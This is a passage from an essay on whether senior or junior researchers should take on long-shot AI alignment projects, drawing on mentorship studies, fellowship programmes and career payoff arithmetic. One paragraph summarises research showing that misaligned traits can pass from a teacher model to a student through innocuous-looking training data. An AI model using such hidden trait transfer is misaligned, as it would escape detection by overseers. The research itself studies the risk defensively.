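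A sponsor's own record may matter more than their career stage. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) covers 250,838 pairs of doctoral students and advisers at American universities. Students of late-career advisers wrote slightly more disruptive papers than students of early-career advisers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for how disruptive the adviser's own work was. Compared with students of late-career advisers, students of early-career advisers published more, received more citations, and had 27.5 percent higher odds of getting a faculty job in the United States within five years. An early-career adviser might therefore suit a student who wants a secure career, but a student who wants to do unusual work should probably choose an adviser who has done it.

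The benefits of a good mentor can take a long time to appear. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who would later win a prize with others whose records had looked the same until then on eleven measures, including citations, publications and number of students. Nobody could yet know who would win, so both groups should have attracted equally able students.

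The future winners' students were about twice as likely to win prizes. But for about the first ten years after graduating, they averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other group. A funder that compared the two groups after five years would have backed the mentors whose students were less likely to win prizes. Ma and colleagues think the future winners passed on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem. The students may also have gained from their mentors' connections, which matter when committees choose prizewinners.

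Having a second supervisor from another field seems to make a student's career outcome less predictable. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring fields, and measured success by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. People with several supervisors did better than people with one. Those whose supervisors had unrelated expertise were more likely to have many students later, but also more likely to have none. A student supervised jointly by Brandt and an alignment researcher would be taking a similar risk, and would need a stronger guarantee than most.

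### How far should the junior move from the sponsor's work?

In the study by Ma and colleagues, students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. The paper says that going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which multiplies the odds by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. If 10 percent of fully independent students won a prize, only about 2.4 percent of fully dependent ones would. (The paper's regression table implies an even steeper drop.)

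This doesn't prove that leaving a mentor's topic causes success. The most able students may be the first to leave, and prize committees may give mentors the credit for joint work.

A larger study suggests that students can also move too far from their mentors' work. *Exaptation* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 500,000 mentoring relationships in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and found that students who moved a moderate distance from their mentors' topics had the most impact. The most cited fifth of students were more likely than others to combine their mentor's topics with new ones, and slightly less likely to work only on new ones. Students also tended to take up topics that their mentors had worked on but did not dominate.

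That suggests a sponsor could share out long shots by offering a junior an old side question the sponsor never had time for, then letting the junior take it somewhere new. However, Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, which leaves out the people we most need to know about when judging long shots, those whose careers ended early because they left a mentor's topic.

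Juniors may also do better if they leave a sponsor's agenda gradually. In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences. Students who wrote more of their papers with their mentors published more in highly cited journals during training, but less afterwards. Those who kept some of their old topics and co-authors in the first three years after training did better later. These findings are correlations, and publishing in a highly cited journal is a poor sign of boldness.

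### How alignment pairs juniors with mentors

Alignment programmes pair junior researchers with senior ones on a large scale. MATS, a non-profit that trains people for AI safety research, matches fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups. Anthropic and OpenAI run similar programmes with their own staff as mentors.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
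| Length | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more | 4 months | Just under 5 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month plus housing and meals, then $7,680 a month | $3,850 a week in early 2026 | A monthly stipend |
| Who picks the problem | Fellow and mentor, usually within the mentor's agenda | Mentors pitch ideas, fellows choose and shape one | Fellows work with mentors in areas OpenAI lists |
| Published work | More than 215 publications, with 631 alumni | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published | First group finishes in February 2027 |

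According to MATS, one or more mentors with a shared agenda lead each stream of its programme, and the final matching uses mentors' and applicants' rankings of each other. MATS (2026) says that fellows settle the scope of their projects with their mentors in the early weeks.

These programmes are for newcomers of any age. Anthropic launched its pilot mainly to help mid-career professionals move into AI safety. Brandt could therefore be the junior partner in one of these pairs, learning from someone half her age, and could return to her chair if the project failed.

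Lerner would have no such guarantee. Anthropic told applicants in early 2026 that it did not promise any full-time offers, though it now reports that over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company. At MATS, more than 80 percent of those who apply for the extension get it, and 75 percent of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security. None of these figures reaches the 93 percent that Lerner would need. They also cover all fellows, while he needs to know what happens to those whose projects fail. On the other hand, some people who left the field probably did so by choice.

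One influential result from the Anthropic programme is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others studied as fellows. Their mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, who also helped start the work on emergent misalignment. The fellows had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it began to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so a dangerous trait could spread through data that looks harmless.

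If the project followed the programme's usual course, a mentor proposed the question and the fellows chose and shaped it. The finding was surprising, but the project was probably not a long shot like ARC's agenda. A team can test the idea by training a model on numbers and then asking about its favourite animal, so the idea could have failed without using up a four-month fellowship.

### Inherited agendas

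Mentors who suggest ideas will mostly suggest their own, which may waste a newcomer's fresh view. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Uzzi's business school, describes scholars' old worry about "cloning", in which mentors push students towards careers just like their own.

*The Longevity of Innovation* found that scientists resemble their advisers in how readily they change fields. The resemblance was weaker for an adviser's later students and for students further from their adviser in career age, though both effects were small. Steimer reports that in the *Science* study of ageing and disruption, young members of older teams came under pressure to adopt older ideas.

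A long shot sometimes needs junior researchers to inherit a senior researcher's agenda. ARC, for example, needs people to test its central claim, and it is among the groups supplying MATS mentors for summer 2027, so a fellow could spend twelve weeks testing that claim. Inheriting agendas would be a bigger problem if nearly all newcomers entered the field through such programmes, because the field would then explore mainly what its current mentors already believe.

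Some juniors do go their own way, as Hubinger says he did when he was an intern at MIRI. About 10 percent of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. He says in a MATS announcement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", though he is now a MATS mentor and so isn't neutral. Founding an organisation also differs from starting a new agenda, and nobody knows how many of these alumni would have founded something anyway.

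### Programmes too short for a long shot

Four months is very little time for a project that will probably fail. The fast agenda from the earlier example has a 40 percent chance each year of showing a clear sign of progress if it is workable, so a fellow who worked on it for four months would have a 16 percent chance of seeing that sign. Twelve weeks at MATS followed by a full year's extension would raise the chance to 47 percent. For the slow agenda, with a 5 percent chance each year, the same fifteen months would give only 6 percent.

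Researchers in other fields describe needing support for much longer. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), which draws on a survey of space physicists, found that most of those who became established first had several years of continuous support. They also needed senior scientists willing to hand over responsibility.

The programmes make the problem worse by expecting results. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to finish with a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and Anthropic also aims for its fellows to produce something public. A fellow who needs a job afterwards has good reason to avoid projects that might leave them with nothing to show.

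The MATS extension partly addresses this objection. About 75 percent of fellows continue into it, and it accounts for about 60 percent of the time fellows spend in the programme. Admission depends on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work from the first twelve weeks. In the past, the reviewed work has been a research plan and a poster, neither of which requires a positive result. The first twelve weeks can therefore serve as a short trial of the person and the idea. But even fifteen months is far shorter than the four or five years that the Howard Hughes investigators, who were already established, took to pull ahead of their peers.

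### Who gets the credit?

When a junior succeeds at a long shot, much of the credit may go to a better-known sponsor. Ma and colleagues suggest that writing many papers with a mentor can make a student look less independent. In the example, Lerner's only reason to take the long shot is the extra credit, so losing some of it matters even if the sponsor fully guarantees his post. The long shot is then worth 10 + 1.5*s* to him, where *s* is his share of the credit for a breakthrough. The safe project is worth 10.9 if he keeps all the credit for it, so he should refuse the long shot if his share would be less than 60 percent.

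Sponsors can help juniors get credit for their work. Anthropic's pilot aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. Steimer reports that the *Science* study's team wants institutions to let more early-career scientists lead projects and share the role of corresponding author, the person who answers for the paper. The space physicists suggested giving juniors named responsibility for particular tasks in large collaborations.

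A sponsor can also increase the total credit. If a sponsor's name gets a strange idea twice as much attention, half the credit may be worth as much to Lerner as all of it would be without the sponsor. That would help him most if he were unknown, but he already has high standing in alignment. Brandt's name carries little weight there, so if they worked together, Lerner would be more likely to get the credit than to lose it.

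## Does evidence from other sciences carry over to alignment?

Most of the evidence on tenure, age, grants and mentors comes from sciences much older than alignment. Alignment researchers disagree about who should attempt ambitious work, and they base their views mostly on what they have seen in the field.

### How ambitious should a beginner be?

In 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote on LessWrong that he wished the typical AI safety researcher were much more ambitious. He blamed the way jobs and funding work. He also thanked people who had tried risky research directions that failed, since they had probably received little money or credit for it.

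One commenter answered that the typical researcher is probably new to AI safety, and perhaps to research, and so should not be much more ambitious. Braun partly agreed. He encourages narrow projects, especially for new researchers, as long as they know they have chosen something narrow and why.

Another commenter thought that people with ambitious research programmes tend to have less experience. That would be a pity, because researchers develop "taste", a sense of which problems are worth working on, through experience. But this is one person's impression, and alignment has so few experienced researchers that most people in the field, ambitious or not, will be fairly new.

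Others doubted that ambition helps. One wrote that it often makes research worse because people ignore interesting results that they can't yet see how to scale up. Another thought that interpretability had probably been bad for the field, since its researchers could have done something more useful, and that its air of ambition had lowered the quality of the work. But this critic was glad that ARC had attempted its agenda, so the complaint was about interpretability and how people had pursued it, not long shots in general.

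Neel Nanda has become less ambitious about interpretability. In Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda went from seeing it as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", and he thinks the field is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the fullest advice to beginners in *AGI safety career advice* (2023). He tells them to find the best mentor they can, even outside alignment, and to choose work that gives them quick feedback. He warns them against purely conceptual research, which he thinks is useless until somebody turns it into code or proofs. A senior researcher with years of hands-on work might be able to think mainly about high-level solutions, he says, but a junior can't plan on that.

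Ngo thinks alignment theory is the part of the field where a few successes matter most and nearly everything else comes to nothing. He thinks it seems to need exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning and good philosophical judgement. He isn't optimistic about any of the theoretical directions he lists, but thinks even partial success could matter a great deal. His favourites include Paul Christiano's and Vanessa Kosoy's. He says people occasionally do great work without a mentor, so his advice allows for people like Kosoy, who began her theory in her spare time. But a field that applied his advice strictly might have turned her away.

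Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about ten years on what he considers the core problems, gives almost the opposite advice in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He wants beginners to work on complete plans for safe AI from the start. He suggests they take a plan, look for the fundamental reason it can't work, and do this about five times before proposing one or two of their own. He argues that someone who works on only one component won't notice when a plan has merely moved the difficulty to another.

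Ngo and Benson-Tilsen disagree about what quick feedback teaches. Ngo thinks beginners need experiments that give an answer within days to learn how to do research at all. Benson-Tilsen expects people who stick to tidy empirical or mathematical questions to miss the problem, because minds are large and complicated and nobody yet has the right concepts for them. Neither offers data. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the very newest biomedical researchers had no special advantage in trying new ideas, which slightly supports Ngo's view, but good mentors are much easier to find in biomedicine than in alignment.

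Benson-Tilsen also doesn't think most people should attempt the core problems. He thinks stopping the development of very capable AI is more important, and he advises anyone who does attempt them to make sure they can leave.

### Few permanent posts and well-paid alternatives

The studies of tenure followed professors, and alignment has few professors. Until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. So an established professor who moved into alignment ten years ago risked some of their reputation, even with a secure salary. That risk is smaller now that the idea of transformative AI is more mainstream, which should make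 it easier to recruit people like Hanne Brandt, the tenured physicist.

Some older newcomers to AI safety still meet suspicion from people already in the field. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent more than twenty years in public health, mostly in government. Several people in AI safety said that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to be a good fit. The commenter replied that public health constantly requires decisions on new problems with too little information. That sounds like decent preparation for a long shot, though someone looking for a job has an incentive to describe their experience that way.

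Many alignment researchers work at AI companies. These jobs pay very well but, unlike a professor's tenure, don't protect a line of research, because the company can decide that something else is more urgent. Braun and one of his critics agreed that company jobs steer people towards the problems that matter to the company now, but disagreed about whether funders do the same.

High pay can still provide security through savings. Someone who earns four times their living costs after tax, and spends only what they need, saves three years of living costs for every year of work. After two years at a company, they could work on a long shot for six years without a grant. Ngo similarly noted in a 2019 essay, *The career and the community*, that well-paid jobs let people save enough for a safety net. People with such savings may have had a short career and no permanent post, yet they have several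 secure years ahead. The studies of tenured professors and grant winners have no equivalent group.

It is harder to say whether they would use the freedom. Each year they live on savings, they give up a large salary, and the researchers companies pay most are often the ones others in the field would most like to see attempt something difficult. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes encouraging its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for the best people, which narrows the pay gap but doesn't close it.

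According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, research jobs in AI safety often bring more status, more money and better access to offices and advisers than starting an organisation, and the field tends to filter out people who tolerate risk. If that is right, the field would be short of risk-takers at every age, and the shortage would most affect long shots that need a new organisation, as ARC's did.

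Researchers without savings or a permanent post depend heavily on the people around them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics what stops them from running studies with human participants. It found that gaps in mentoring, organisation and professional rewards affect juniors most. One participant had to abandon a neuroscience-based study after losing a major grant, and some juniors found collaborators by writing to strangers. These obstacles affected ordinary studies, so they would presumably be worse for a long shot that few people understand. The evidence from older sciences carries over well here, because insecure researchers in alignment seem to face the same pressures with less support.

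Ngo's 2019 essay describes another harm from failure, which academic studies don't measure. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which alignment has drawn many of its researchers. People who commit their careers to something that fails lose more in a community that gives status according to how much good each person does. He wanted the community to say explicitly that such people were still welcome, and thought this would be easier if more of its members had jobs elsewhere. Brandt has colleagues in physics who don't care whether her alignment project works, but Dov Lerner, who joined the field at 20, may risk the good opinion of most of his friends as well as his income.

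### Judging work without quick feedback

Studies of age and risk in other sciences usually count citations or prizes. These imperfect measures have some connection to whether the work was right, because other researchers use results that hold up and eventually drop those that don't.

The connection between citations and progress is weaker in alignment. The systems that worry researchers most don't exist yet, so a method can look good on today's models and attract hundreds of citations, then fail on later models. If a study repeated the Hughes comparison in alignment and found that secure researchers wrote more highly cited papers, that would be little evidence that they had made AI safer.

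Weak feedback also makes experience less valuable. People learn to judge research by making many guesses and seeing which were right, so thirty years of experience should improve someone's judgement more in a field that corrects its mistakes than in one that doesn't. One participant in the discussion of Braun's post said that MATS had tried hard to teach research taste, at least until 2024, with mixed results. Another thought the effort had failed, because nobody had a good way to tell whether people's taste was improving.

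Both also doubted that taste carries over from other fields. If they are right, Brandt's judgement about physics would help her little in choosing alignment problems, and Lerner's eight years would have taught him less than eight years in physics would. This counts against the argument that experienced people should take the long shots because they choose better, but it doesn't strengthen the case for early-career researchers, who have had even less practice. It favours people who work on problems where an idea can be shown to be wrong, as ARC now tries to do.

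Benson-Tilsen's exercise of breaking plans lets researchers get feedback without waiting for advanced AI. It can show that a plan is hopeless but not that a plan is good, and a beginner who stops looking for flaws too early will mistake a bad plan for a sound one.

Funders have the same difficulty. One commenter wrote, with 80 percent confidence, that only a few dozen people are equipped to judge many ambitious proposals, and that those people have strong opinions and favourite directions of their own. In the life sciences, star scientists' direct control over money explained little about why outsiders stayed away, but it could explain more in a field with so few possible judges. However, Braun said that funders ask leading interpretability researchers about proposals far less often than those researchers could handle.

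Planck's principle may not carry over well either, because it is about people defending an established theory. Benson-Tilsen calls alignment "pre-paradigm", meaning that its researchers don't yet agree even on how to state the main problem. If he is right, young researchers have no orthodoxy to escape, and older researchers are more likely to be attached to their own agendas than to a shared theory. Interpretability may be an exception. Lee Sharkey of Goodfire argued in a 2025 essay that it isn't pre-paradigmatic. If he is right, the evidence on resistance to new theories would apply better to interpretability than to the rest of alignment.

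### When a failure passes for a success

A failed long shot in most sciences wastes time and money, but in alignment, a failure mistaken for a success could persuade a company to release a dangerous system. The critic of interpretability in the Braun discussion wished that interpretability researchers had been much more careful in describing their progress on ambitious goals.

To see how much this matters, take the earlier long shot, with a 5 percent chance of a result worth 30, against a safe project worth 0.9 on average. The long shot is ahead by 0.6. Now suppose that a failure which everybody believes is a success does as much harm as a real success does good, so it costs 30. The long shot keeps its lead only if people are fooled by fewer than

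0.6 ÷ (0.95 × 30) = 2.1 percent

of its failures. Somebody has to catch about 98 of every 100. If reviewers caught only 90, the long shot would be worth 1.5 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 30 = −1.35, and the field would be better off if nobody tried it.

The invented numbers overstate the danger for some projects. ARC's claim would fail visibly if its estimates of a network's accuracy were wrong. Software can check a mathematical proof, but not whether the proof's model of the world is right. The danger is greater for work like complete reverse-engineering, where researchers have struggled to say what score would be good enough.

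This difference makes judgement more valuable in alignment than in the fields where economists have studied risk-taking, and that seems to favour experienced people. But the harm from a false claim of success also depends on how many people believe it. If Yoshua Bengio wrongly announced that Scientist AI worked, governments might act on it, whereas few people would act on the same announcement from a first-year student. A famous researcher is also likely to have defended the idea in public for years, so senior researchers may be better at noticing a false success in somebody else's project than in their own.

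Benson-Tilsen worries that individuals make the same mistake about their own work. He would rather people openly decided not to make the sacrifices that working on the core problems requires than took a related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed those problems. That temptation has little to do with age and grows with the salary on offer.

### A short horizon for everyone

In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers on AI risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50 percent chance of AGI. If AI makes human researchers obsolete then, researchers of any age have about seven years left to do research.

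Seven years is also a short time for the kinds of benefits measured in other sciences to appear. The benefits of the Hughes appointments took four or five years to show, so similar benefits in alignment could just about arrive in time. Most of the benefits of good mentoring that Ma and colleagues measured would come too late, so mentoring in alignment has to be justified by its effects in the first few years.

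Lerner also has less to lose if his horizon is short. His post was worth 10 over a career with 41 years left, or about 0.24 a year, so seven years of it are worth about 1.7. The safe project is then worth 0.9 × (1.7 + 1) = 2.4 to him and the long shot 0.05 × (1.7 + 30) = 1.6, so he should still play safe. But the gap is much smaller, and he would need to be only 59 percent sure of a sponsor's promise, instead of 93 percent, for it to close the gap. Without any promise, he would take the long shot only if he expected to work for less than three more years.

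This assumes that Lerner cares about the result itself, not just its effect on his career, and that each year in his post matters equally. If alignment researchers can do the most good in the last two years before AGI, losing his post just before then would be much worse for him.

The short horizon weakens one common argument for keeping beginners away from long shots. In 2019 Ngo advised most people in effective altruism to spend their first few years building skills, contacts and a reputation, often outside the movement. He was very uncertain, but thought it plausible that this would often make them more than ten times as valuable later. Suppose a graduate could either produce one unit of alignment work a year now, or train elsewhere for five years and then produce some multiple of that each year.

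| Value a year after training | Total over 7 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 7 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 45 |
| 10 | 20 | 150 |

Training is clearly the better choice over 20 years, but over seven it is worthwhile only if it makes the graduate at least 3.5 times as productive. By 2023, Ngo was warning that because PhDs take a long time and very capable AI might come soon, students should make sure their supervisor would be glad to supervise work relevant to alignment.

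People who already have useful training should gain the most from this change. Brandt has finished hers and needs perhaps a year or two to learn what alignment researchers have already tried. Coefficient Giving says that funds received now are worth more than funds received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. That also favours people who can start at once, whatever their age.

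A deadline also lowers the value of some long shots no matter who attempts them. Amodei wrote of succeeding at interpretability before models reach "an overwhelming level of power", and complete understanding that came two years after then would be worth far less. Long shots at the core problems lose even more value. Benson-Tilsen compares today's position to trying to reach the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, studies of current models are like better sketches of the moon, and most mathematical theory is like the early work that led, much later, to calculus. He imagines that some unknown approach might solve alignment within 50 years. Anyone who agrees with him and expects AGI by 2033 should conclude that slowing AI down matters more than who does the research.

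### What happens when AI makes attempts cheaper?

AI systems now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that solved an old problem about the quickest way to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a network. The three wrote that an AI model had generated all the main ideas. Their own contribution was to check, simplify and clarify the proof.

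AI also runs alignment experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had automated researchers work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It compared them with 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. The paper warns that its results may not hold for open-ended research that is hard to supervise, a category that includes many long shots. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

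Braun ran into the same limit in his own work. He had estimated that better AI tools could speed up his research three to five times, but two months later he lowered this to one and a half to two times, over 6 to 12 months of progress. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that had taken under an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The much stronger models of late 2026 may have raised the figure since. But he lowered it because he lacked clear measurements, which an AI that programs better doesn't provide.

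So AI should speed up some long shots much more than others. It should help a lot with a mathematical agenda that has precise conjectures, because an AI can try many proofs and software can check them. It should help less when researchers are still working out what question to ask. The network problem had been on researchers' lists of open problems for decades, but Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers that nobody has written such a list for alignment and that they will have to find the questions themselves.

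Faster projects also change which risks a researcher without job security can take. Suppose AI lets Lerner finish three projects in the time that one used to take. He no longer has to choose between a safe project and a long shot. The table shows his expected payoff if his employer requires one success or two, again counting his job as worth 10.

| Lerner's projects | One success keeps his post | Two successes keep his post |
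|---|---|---|
| Three safe projects | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Two safe projects and a long shot | 13.2 | 11.5 |

If employers still require only one success, a young researcher with time for more than two projects should include a long shot, even without a sponsor's guarantee. (With time for only two, he should make both safe.) *How to do a PhD in AI safety* recommends a similar mix of ambitious and achievable work to students. But every other young researcher has the same AI tools. If employers come to expect more papers from everybody, he will need two successes, and safe projects will again be the better choice. Whether AI helps junior researchers take risks therefore depends on whether employers raise the bar, and the growing number of papers makes it likely that they will.

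AI gives junior researchers help that used to require seniority, such as programming, research assistance and proof checking at any hour. It also does work for senior researchers that they used to give to juniors. Established researchers have trouble finding time for new ideas, as Ginsparg said, but Brandt could now use a free week to test an idea she would once have needed a postdoc for.

There isn't much evidence yet on whether senior or junior researchers gain more from AI. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) compared papers outside computer science, published between 2000 and 2024, that cited AI research with those that didn't. Senior scholars gained more citations from citing any AI work at all, while junior scholars gained more from citing it heavily. Tan and colleagues expected this pattern because they thought established researchers get credit just for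 taking an interest in a new area and beginners have to show real skill. But the study counts references to AI papers, not the use of AI tools, so it is better evidence about who gets credit than about who makes better discoveries.

For alignment, the more useful distinction may be between people who know the field and people who don't. AI can supply much of the mathematics that Brandt learned in thirty years of physics. It can also read every published alignment paper, but much of what Lerner knows about why people dropped certain ideas was never published. If choosing and framing questions is becoming the scarce skill, AI assistance raises the value of someone like Lerner more than that of a professor from another field or a new student. That advantage could be brief. In the network paper, people chose the problem and the AI came up with the ideas, but AI may not stay worse at choosing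 problems.
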